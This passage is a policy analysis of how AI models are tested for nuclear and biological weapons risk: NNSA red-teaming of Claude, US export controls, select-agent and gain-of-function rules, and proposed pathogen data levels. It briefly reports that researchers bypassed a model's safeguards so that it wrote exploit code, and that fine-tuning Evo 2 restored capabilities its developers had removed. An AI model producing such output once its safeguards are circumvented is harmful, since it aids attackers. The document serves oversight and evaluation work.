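Anthropic publishes much more about its biology tests, which do not depend on state secrets. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and risks released with them in May 2025, gives methods, thresholds and scores for a series of these tests. One used the biosecurity organisation SecureBio's "creative biology" questions, which Anthropic treats as a weak proxy for the skills needed to develop new biological weapons. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, close to the 0.41 of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. When the evaluators kept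 only the best of 30 attempts at each question, Opus 4 reached 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right.

Outsiders can dispute that choice because they can see both numbers. The same issue must arise in the nuclear tests, where an NNSA physicist might recognise the one good answer in 30 and an amateur would not. A red team of experts could therefore overstate how much Claude would help an amateur unless it allowed for this difference, and outsiders cannot check whether it did.

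A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 summarised the company's evaluations under its own safety policy. The summary mentions chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, but not nuclear weapons. Nuclear testing may still have continued, since Anthropic may leave that subject to NNSA, whose results it would not publish anyway.

### Doubts about the arrangement

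Even a favourable result from NNSA would be hard to interpret. Claude learned mostly from material that Anthropic could lawfully collect, which presumably contained few real weapon secrets. If the red team found little of concern, the model may only have lacked the facts, and a later model that reasons better might work them out from public sources. Anthropic justifies the partnership partly on these grounds, saying that nuclear risks need close monitoring as models become more capable. This is a good reason to repeat the tests, since a result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weak evidence about a model released two years later.

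Another doubt concerns the Energy Department's independence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that the US government is weakening reactor safety rules to supply AI data centres with power. It objects to giving the Energy and Defense Departments a say over radiation limits, saying that they may lack the expertise and have an incentive to speed up AI adoption.

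The point about expertise does not apply to weapons, which NNSA understands better than any AI company, but the point about incentives applies more easily. A department that wants its scientists to use Claude has a reason to hope that it is safe, and the Energy Department later announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic under the Genesis Mission, a government programme to use AI in science. The partnership could affect work at all 17 national laboratories.

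NNSA also has reasons to search thoroughly for dangers. Wendin Smith, who spoke to Axios about the tests, was the official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, so a missed threat would have been her office's failure. Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told Axios that the government has "unique expertise" for evaluating some of these risks. She is right, but that expertise does not help outsiders check a conclusion they cannot see.

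### The disputes of 2026

In early 2026 the partnership became part of a dispute over military use of Claude. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out, as Fortune (2026) reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

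According to Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, Hegseth declared that no military contractor could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Such a ban might have stopped AWS from hosting Claude for NNSA. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) that the official notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts.

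The president's order was the greater threat to the nuclear work because it also covered civilian agencies. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed the Energy Department among those affected. Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear-weapons lab with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. In March an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology.

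The six months following the order ended in late August 2026. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the red-teaming stopped, paused or continued. Some other parts of the government kept using Claude. Katz (2026), in *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning*, relayed a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 organisations. The NSA is an intelligence service within the Defense Department and has no connection with NNSA. Katz also wrote that talks between Anthropic and the White House would turn next to agencies outside the Pentagon, which include the Energy Department.

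A later dispute over two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lasted several weeks and ended when the government lifted restrictions on them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. The end of the dispute shows that relations had improved in one respect, but not that NNSA was testing either model.

Anthropic can run its classifier without the government, but updating it would be harder because NNSA wrote the indicators and only NNSA can say whether new ones would reveal classified information. Losing the red-teaming would be worse, since no company can replace the people who know the right answers.

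### Other developers and NNSA's new cloud

Anthropic meant the classifier to be an example for the industry. It said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. There is little public evidence that any has adopted it, or that NNSA has red-teamed another developer's models in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed in 2024 to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks, but that institute is not part of NNSA. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon is for using its models on a classified network.

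NNSA's publicly known AI work with AWS is also about using models. FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* describes a project to try out "core AI concepts" in a classified cloud. The NNSA office that funds weapons work is paying for the project as part of a $30 million contract expected to last until 2027.

In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a larger system, a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, which is Restricted Data classified one level below top secret. The cloud connects the agency's laboratories, plants and production sites, and MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data* reports that it will host NNSA's first Genesis Mission projects. A spokesperson told FedScoop (*NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*) that no earlier cloud had received agency-wide authorisation for this type of data.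 Individual sites may have had their own smaller systems.

A cloud approved for both AI work and Restricted Data removes one practical obstacle to measuring *r* for nuclear weapons. NNSA might even measure it without intending to run a safety test. If the agency fine-tunes a model on weapons data to help its engineers and compares the model's performance before and after, it will learn how much the real data adds. NNSA has not announced such a comparison, and the result would almost certainly be classified.

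## Export controls on weapons-related knowledge

Most dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry is not classified, but export law can still apply to it. The law lets an American company train a model on its own unpublished file about how to produce a dangerous virus, but it restricts which foreigners may see the file, including the company's foreign employees. Evaluation teams employ many foreign specialists, so export controls probably affect their daily work more often than nuclear secrecy does.

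### Two sets of regulations

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Its control list includes many pathogens, their genetic material and the "technology" for developing or producing them, according to Bloomfield and colleagues in *Using export controls to reduce biorisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Technology here means information, and their example is a company's private knowledge of how to produce Nipah virus or the toxin ricin.

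The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. In biology, ITAR applies to agents designed or modified specifically for military use and to the "technical data" needed to design or produce them. Information about growing a natural pathogen would normally fall under the EAR, while information about turning it into a weapon might fall under ITAR. An evaluation that asks a model about every stage of an attack can involve information covered by both.

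Both regimes exclude public information but define it differently. Under the EAR, information counts as "published" if the public can get it and pass it on freely, which includes material on open websites. The EAR also exclude "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. ITAR excludes general scientific principles, and its "public domain" exclusion covers information available through particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research of the kind scientists ordinarily publish. Just Security points out that some training data may therefore be exempt from the EAR but controlled under ITAR.

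The two regimes differ most in how they treat allies. Under the EAR, a company can share certain biological technologies without a licence with nationals of the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons materials. License Exception GOV also permits some transfers to foreign government agencies that work on biodefence or counterproliferation with the United States or an ally. ITAR has exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but they exclude information about biological agents. A British government scientist therefore needs State Department authorisation, as does someone from a non-allied country, though the British scientist is presumably more likely to get it.

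Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first licence from either agency can take a month or more. Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so a company does not have to apply again for every disclosure.

### Deemed exports and help for weapons programmes

Under both regimes' deemed-export rules, sharing controlled information with a foreign colleague in an American office can count as an export to that colleague's country. The EAR defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a U.S. citizen or lawful resident, according to a Harvard Law Review blog essay. In practice, "lawful resident" means a permanent resident, so an engineer on a temporary work visa counts as foreign, however much the employer trusts them.

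The EAR also restrict what US persons may do, wherever they are and whoever is present. Without authorisation, they may not provide any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues raise the case of an American safety researcher who gets a model to describe steps toward modifying a pathogen for use as a weapon. They argue that this should not count as assistance, because testing a model is not developing a weapon, but BIS has not confirmed this reading. It seems right, because the ban depends on what the person knows, and an evaluator who keeps the answer inside the company does not know of any weapons programme that it could benefit.

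A related "catch-all" rule applies to items that are not on any control list. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EAR have for over 30 years prohibited people from exporting any US-origin software or technology that they know would serve certain prohibited ends. CSET thinks this already makes it hard to use American AI systems lawfully to help others develop weapons. Because the rule depends on what the exporter knows, it is unlikely to apply to an honest evaluator.

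### One evaluation under the rules

Suppose a company in San Francisco is using computers in the United States to fine-tune a closed model for a biology test. Three evaluators share the office. One is American, and the other two, a Canadian and a South African, are on work visas. South Africa, unlike Canada, is not a member of the Australia Group.

The evaluators begin with a public dataset of journal papers. All three may read it, train on it and discuss it, because neither regime controls published information. The company should still check where each item came from, since a file from an open website may not meet ITAR's stricter test for what counts as published.

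Next they add a proprietary dataset of unpublished methods for producing a listed pathogen. The American can open and train on it without a licence, because this transfers nothing to a foreigner. The Canadian probably can too, through the Australia Group route. The South African must wait until BIS grants a licence. If part of the dataset concerns an agent modified for military use, the Canadian also needs State Department authorisation for that part.

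When testers question a fine-tuned model, export controls don't restrict who can read an answer that repeats a published paper. But an answer that combines or extends its sources may be new controlled information.

| Material | American | Canadian | South African |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers, or answers that repeat them | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished dual-use data (EAR) | No licence | Usually no licence | BIS licence |
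| Unpublished military data (ITAR) | No licence | State Department authorisation | State Department authorisation |
| New dual-use answers (EAR) | No licence | Usually no licence | BIS licence |
| New military answers (ITAR) | No licence | State Department authorisation | State Department authorisation |

The American never needs an export licence. A company with an all-American team could therefore train a model on controlled biological data and measure *r*, the gain from real hazardous data, without either agency's permission, though other laws might still apply. The company could not lawfully get the equivalent data on nuclear weapons at all. The export rules mainly determine who may help design the test, read the answers and judge them.

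Model answers cause more trouble than datasets because nobody knows an answer's legal status until someone has read it. According to Just Security, an expert typically needs hours to classify technical information. If a test produced 200 doubtful answers and each took two hours to classify, one person would need ten working weeks. A cautious company would have an American read every answer first and withhold doubtful ones from the rest of the team.

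Universities, national laboratories and defence companies already manage this problem with technology control plans, which typically include logging who uses a system, screening staff and limiting physical and digital access. Just Security recommends the same for AI companies, whose unreleased models may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. With a control plan, the South African can keep working on other parts of the evaluation but still cannot read the restricted answers.

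British and EU rules would treat the same office more leniently. They cover intangible transfers, such as emailing controlled technology abroad or letting someone in another country open it on a server, but they have no general deemed-export rule. In London or Paris, all three evaluators could normally read the dual-use file at work, and the company would generally need a licence only to send it out of the UK or the EU. Both the UK's Export Control Order 2008 and the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation exempt public information and basic scientific research. British and EU rules are stricter when someone knows the technology is for weapons of mass destruction, and British law can then restrict even a transfer inside the country. A European institute can therefore assemble a team of mixed nationalities more easily, though American rules still govern what an American company may send it.

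### Whether the rules weaken testing

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export controls meant to prevent biological weapons may be making them more likely. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign, and a company that wants their help must wait for licences while competitors release their models, restrict the test to Americans and accept a worse one, or go ahead and risk penalties. Companies try to finish evaluations within weeks, so a month's delay matters. A single evaluation may also need several authorisations from different agencies, and fixing the weaknesses it finds may involve further transfers of controlled information. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that some companies will respond by testing less.

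The argument is strongest for ITAR and for experts from outside the Australia Group, such as Chinese nationals. It is weaker for the paper's first examples, experts from Canada, the United Kingdom and the EU, because the Australia Group route covers many of their exchanges on dual-use biology, as the paper itself states. A company that plans ahead could also get multiyear authorisations for its regular staff, so that much of the delay would occur only once. New hires and outside specialists needed at short notice would still have to wait.

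Bloomfield and colleagues do not name a company that dropped or narrowed a test because of these rules. Their best evidence that the rules hinder testing in practice is that OpenAI listed export controls among its "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" when it asked the White House for relief in October 2025. OpenAI is in a position to know whether the rules get in its way, but it would also benefit from lighter ones. The legal obstacle is well documented, but its effect on the quality of tests is still mostly predicted rather than observed.

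The paper also concedes that the same rules give companies a reason to test. If a public model gives controlled information to a foreign user, the developer may have made an unlawful export. Civil penalties do not depend on fault, so a developer can face them even if it did not know what its model could produce. But criminal penalties require a wilful violation, and a company that tests its model, records that it produces controlled information and releases it anyway has created evidence against itself. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the company not run the test.

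### What public models already produce

The Law Reform Institute, a US legal research group, checked whether models already produce information that ITAR would control. Khawam and Schnabel, two of the three people who made the argument above, lead the institute, so its findings are not independent support for it.

Just Security reports that the institute tested publicly available models from four leading US developers on several categories of the US Munitions List, ITAR's list of military items. The institute worked with an expert who had helped the State Department decide which items fall under ITAR. They asked straightforward questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

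The check shows that this can happen, but not how often. The institute did not build anything to test whether the information was correct, and an answer can look like a weapons specification and still be wrong. It also kept the categories secret to avoid giving readers a guide to evading ITAR, so outsiders cannot tell whether biology was among them or check whether the same details were already public. The result depends on an expert's judgement of what "would likely" qualify, which is not an official ruling. However, a determined user could probably get more than the simple questions produced.

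If the expert was right, developers may already be exporting controlled information every day. The EAR define an exporter as the person in the United States with authority to control the sending of an item. Just Security argues that for a closed model this must be the company that runs it, since the foreign user is the recipient. The company could not easily rely on the exclusion for published information, because a chatbot writes each answer for one person rather than making it available to the public.

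When a foreign member of the public and a foreign evaluator ask a model the same question, the law treats both answers as possible exports. The company is much more likely to enforce the law against the evaluator, because the answer is logged at work and the company's lawyers must classify it, whereas nobody may ever notice what a member of the public asks a released model at home.

### Weights trained on controlled data

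Neither agency has settled whether training a model on controlled data makes the model itself controlled. The argument for control, as with Restricted Data, is that a user might recover the original file from the weights. The argument against it is that the weights are numbers with many uses, most of them unrelated to the file. The answer could depend on how easily the model reproduces the data, which would require another test. Until an agency decides, the careful course is to give the weights the same protection as the most restricted file used in training.

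In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export classification for the weights of advanced models, the only US rule written specifically for weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that it applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computer operations, including any fine-tuning. BIS believed that no existing model met its criteria. The threshold took no account of the training data, so a small model fine-tuned on the most hazardous data would have fallen below it.

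The rule also exempted models whose weights the developer had published. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send a powerful closed model to one customer abroad, but not to publish the weights of an equally powerful one. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission removed the classification for weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

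### The June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models

The government in effect applied export controls directly to a model five months before it rescinded that rule. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of approved partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". His letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, explicitly included deemed exports.

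The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's less capable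 models could do the same. The dispute was about hacking, and nobody publicly alleged that either model had revealed how to make a biological or chemical weapon.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), on 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

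Many export lawyers doubted that the order was lawful. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Anthropic's customers use its models this way. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown calls it new for the department to treat a model or access to one as something it can control. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

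Lutnick cited one power that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that allows BIS to require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it odd to use a rule about particular countries to exclude nearly all foreigners. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, so the case may be moot.

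The June order was broader than the ordinary rules, under which the need for a licence depends on what a particular file or answer contains. The order required a licence for access to the model, so a Canadian evaluator would have needed one even to test Fable 5 with harmless questions. It had no exception for safety testing.

The order affected foreign evaluators, although the public record does not show how much testing they lost. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The order's wording covered AISI because it is a foreign government body. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) confirms that the ban included foreign employees of US companies and cyber defenders from partner countries. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports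 that the British government lobbied for an exemption. Neither AISI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether AISI had any separate access between 12 and 30 June.

American government testers kept working while the controls were in force. In those weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the Amazon technique, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations but was still negotiating with the government over its international partners.

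The end of the controls did not guarantee foreign testers access to later models. According to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. Comparable US organisations did get it. Anthropic has not explained the decision. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, but by late September there were reports that it would not get new models from either company (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI depends on companies choosing to share their models, so it can lose access even when no export control applies.

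## Pathogen rules and the US research policy of July 2026

Export controls exempt published research, so an evaluator may train a model on most existing data about dangerous pathogens unless another law forbids it. The Federal Select Agent Program, the most likely other source of restrictions, regulates physical material, not data. It controls who in the United States may keep organisms such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, so it can restrict an evaluator who later needs such material to check whether a model's dangerous answer is right.

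### Registration and vetting

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and an agency of the Department of Agriculture run the programme that regulates them. The programme's human health rules, *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) in the Code of Federal Regulations, list 36 agents and toxins that threaten people and eight more that both agencies regulate.

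Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers these materials needs a certificate of registration, with a few exceptions such as hospital laboratories that find an agent in a patient's sample. A certificate covers one location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. The applicant must appoint a Responsible Official who is physically present at the site. The Attorney General then carries out a security risk assessment of that official, the organisation and its owners, though public universities and government agencies need one only for the official. The government can refuse an applicant whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

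Each person who will have access to an agent also needs an assessment and approval. This approval gives access to organisms but not to classified information, and a security clearance does not replace it. A nuclear physicist with a Q clearance, for example, would still need the approval to access an agent.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the United States has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond those in this programme. The lack of such a law may be why people expect the programme to cover more than it does.

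### Why a sequence file is not a select agent

Besides whole organisms, the rules cover DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus or the toxic form of a listed toxin. They also cover genetically modified versions of the listed agents.

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates genomes only as physical molecules, not as sequences stored in a file. Its *Guidance on the Regulation of Select Agent and Toxin Nucleic Acids* gives "select agent nucleic acid sequence information" as an example of something the programme does not regulate. The guidance does not mention journal papers, laboratory protocols or tables of measurements, but like sequence information, these are not organisms, toxins or molecules.

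The programme therefore does not stop an evaluator from holding pathogen data, fine-tuning a model on it, judging the model's answers, or sharing and publishing any of this. If a model writes out the genome of a listed virus, the programme does not apply until somebody makes the molecule. A separate criminal statute forbids making or possessing the smallpox virus without the health secretary's authority, but it too covers the virus, not information about it.

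The Select Agent Program does not bar American evaluators from training models on published pathogen data. Those who decline do so because of caution, company policy or fear of bad publicity. Unpublished data may still need an export licence before a foreign colleague can see it.

### Checking an answer in a laboratory

Some biological design models predict how a change to a virus would affect its behaviour. An evaluator can score these predictions against experiments that others have published, as Maiwald and colleagues did with their protein model. If nobody has done the relevant experiment, someone has to do it before the evaluator can check the prediction.

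An AI company could not do this quickly for a listed agent. It would need a registered laboratory, approved staff and a Responsible Official, or a partner with all three. Even the partner might have to wait, because a laboratory must get its certificate amended before it changes its activities.

Making new training data poses the same problem. An evaluator can lawfully measure *r*, the gain from real hazardous data, for anything already in a public database. But the most skilled attackers might run their own experiments and train on the new data, which the evaluator cannot easily reproduce.

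The programme still leaves some laboratory checks possible. Many viruses are not on its list, including the ordinary form of the virus that causes Covid-19, and evaluators can sometimes use a harmless relative in place of a listed agent. But if a model proposes a more dangerous virus, the most direct test is to make it, and an evaluator should be reluctant to do that even if the law allows it.

Buying the DNA adds another check. On 5 November 2026 the White House released a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. According to the Congressional Research Service, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy this material, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers, which must verify the customer and the sequence. The policy does not bind privately funded evaluators, but they may well buy from the same companies, some of which already screen orders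 under an industry protocol. Such screening should catch an order based on a model's most worrying answer, and the evaluator would then have to explain it.

Government laboratories are better placed to check a model's answers. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* says that Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos each have powerful computers, secure data systems and biology laboratories. The article is about developing medicines, but the same facilities would let a laboratory train a model on sensitive data and then test some of its predictions.

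### The ban on dangerous gain-of-function research

A second set of rules restricts federal funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (research that gives an organism new or stronger properties). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, set out the detailed rules.

Research counts as dangerous under the policy if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects and helping it resist treatment. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as uncontrolled spread of a disease. Federal agencies may not fund this research in the US or abroad.

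If research could potentially lead to one of the seven outcomes, but without a substantial risk of it, the policy calls it "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies may fund it after a review:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal meets either definition.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution make a first comparison of its risks and benefits.
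3. If an agency is considering funding the work, they write a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiments as needed to rule out dangerous research.
4. A single independent body, which serves all the agencies, makes a recommendation. It should normally take no more than 90 days, or 30 for some public health emergencies and matters critical to national security.

Researchers cannot use the review to get banned research approved, because its purpose is to ensure that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. This is a problem for a federally funded evaluator who wants to confirm that a model's suggested change would make a virus more transmissible. The experiment would be intended to produce one of the seven outcomes, and the policy has no exception for testing AI models. The evaluator could look for a milder experiment, but it would be weaker evidence about the model's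 suggestion.

The policy also affects evaluators who do no laboratory work. In *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts told Infection Control Today that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Less research would also give evaluators fewer new measurements to score models against, though attackers would have fewer to train models on.

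### When the policy takes effect and what it replaced

The policy sets a series of deadlines, counted from 20 July, rather than a single effective date. Agencies had until 18 October to establish the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own committees. Infection Control Today states that the policy takes effect in mid-November, which matches the deadline for guidance.

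Older restrictions continue in the meantime. Under a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, grantees must keep projects already flagged as potentially dangerous paused until the agency sets its own requirements (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The pause ends only when both the guidance and the review body are in place.

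The new policy replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens, along with the earlier policies that the 2024 one had combined. It leaves the Select Agent Program and export controls unchanged. The policy describes itself as a move from lists of agents to a judgement of risk, so it can apply to a virus that is not a select agent.

### Computational work

Most AI evaluations are unaffected because the policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even if it designs new forms of biological agents. The policy does apply when a proposal includes plans to make or modify the resulting agent. As with select agents, the important step is making the organism from the file. An evaluator can train a model on viral data and read its designs, but needs to consider the policy before asking a federally funded laboratory to build one.

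The exception is work that involves an "entity of concern". The term covers research in a country of concern, and research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The government was to publish the relevant lists by 17 November. A federally funded group could not test a biological model jointly with a listed foreign institute, even if nobody touched a pathogen. The definition does not appear to cover a foreign national who works in an American office, although export controls can restrict what that person reads.

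Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes a new oversight body that will review the use of AI in biology. The policy itself calls only for an interagency group to "monitor advancements" and gives that group no power to approve or stop an evaluation.

### Whom the policy binds

The policy binds scientists who receive or apply for federal life-science funding, institutions that receive it, and the agencies that provide it. It does not bind a privately funded evaluator at a company with no such funding. The government only "strongly" encourages the company to adopt equivalent checks, and warns that the company might otherwise lose eligibility for federal funding and contracts. The policy acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require a new statute.

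A university that receives federal money must screen all its life-science research, including privately funded work. Each year, it must report any privately funded work that meets either definition to its main federal funder. The ban on federal funding does not itself make that work unlawful, but few universities will want to report it.

| Who pays for the work | Training or questioning a model | Making the organism it describes |
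|---|---|---|
| A company with no federal life-science funding | Not bound, but encouraged to run equivalent checks | Not bound, but encouraged to run equivalent checks |
| A private sponsor, at a federally funded university | University must screen it | University must screen it and report it if it meets either definition |
| A federal agency | Allowed unless it involves an entity of concern | Banned if dangerous; needs review if potentially dangerous |

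If the organism is a select agent, registration and vetting apply in every row of the last column.

The large AI developers mostly pay for their own evaluations, so they usually belong in the first row. That could change if one of them accepted federal money for biology research. The policy's definition of a research institution includes corporations, so the developer would have to screen its privately funded biology research as well.

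### Fine-tuning on viruses that a developer left out

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learns patterns in DNA. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, it trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, from all domains of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms to make the model less useful for designing dangerous ones. As intended, the released model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses.

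James Black and colleagues tested whether someone could reverse this. According to a summary by Bloomfield and colleagues, Black's team fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from some human-infecting viruses and tested it on others they had held back. The fine-tuned model predicted the held-back sequences better than the original model did, and was also better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus escape immunity. The two papers share some authors, so the summary is not an independent assessment.

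None of the US rules described here prevented this experiment. The model was trained on sequence files, so the Select Agent Program did not apply, and the work was purely computational. The researchers also did not need to make a virus, because they could compare the predictions with known sequences and variants. However, this method works only for questions somebody has already answered, and doing well on them does not show that a model could design a working virus.

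The experiment shows that *r* was above zero for these tasks. It does not show how much better real data worked than proxy data, because the comparison was with the original Evo 2, not a version fine-tuned on harmless sequences. Maiwald and colleagues did compare against fine-tuning on harmless data for proteins, and found that harmless data alone produced most of the improvement. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on only harmless data might also have produced much of the gain, or it might have produced very little.

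The article on the time window concludes that evaluations should allow for plausible gains from more data, including proprietary and state-held datasets that outsiders cannot inspect.

### The proposal to restrict new pathogen data

One response is to make the missing data harder to get. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, propose restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data and leaving almost everything else open. More than 100 researchers endorsed an earlier, more general appeal from a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology, which called for preventing harmful uses of AI and for a system of data access control. The specific restrictions came later, so the common description of the proposal as "endorsed by more than 100 researchers" overstates its support. The appeal itself needed support from only 10% of conference attendees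 to be accepted, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

Bloomfield and colleagues sort pathogen data into five levels taken from a companion paper, which calls them Biosecurity Data Levels. The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
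|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with a log of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
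| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural forms | Pre-screening, in a secure environment |

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn these categories into precise rules. Unlike the July policy, the rules would apply to all scientists, whoever funded their work. They would cover only newly created data, and policymakers would lift them for a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

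The argument for this approach is that good biological data is expensive and takes expertise to produce, whereas computing power and code are widely available. Bloomfield and colleagues think that controlling the data needed for adversarial fine-tuning would reduce the worry about releasing models openly. In the inability argument, these controls would lower the *r* that attackers can reach, so a developer could show that a model is safe with a smaller margin than if everyone had the data.

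### Objections to the data levels

The most obvious objection is that the data already online would stay there. Attackers could still do what Black and colleagues did to Evo 2, because the proposal doesn't cover existing sequences. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes a similar point about third parties who fine-tune models on whatever remains on the web. The restrictions would do little about today's models and datasets, but they would matter more over time if new experiments produced much more informative data than the old ones.

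The levels might also be wrong about which data is dangerous, because they are based on the assumption that measurements of a virus's behavior add more than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive and reproduce. If larger models can predict its other properties the same way, restricting the measurements would achieve little, and the levels would need revision. Experiments like the one on Evo 2 have so far provided only limited evidence on this question.

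Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, says it is an open question whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or must cover more of biology. Broader controls would leave fewer gaps but slow more harmless research. Outbreaks make the choice harder, since data on a new virus is most useful to doctors when it is also most worrying. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during an outbreak, but a slow decision could lead to deaths, and nobody can take the data back once it is public.

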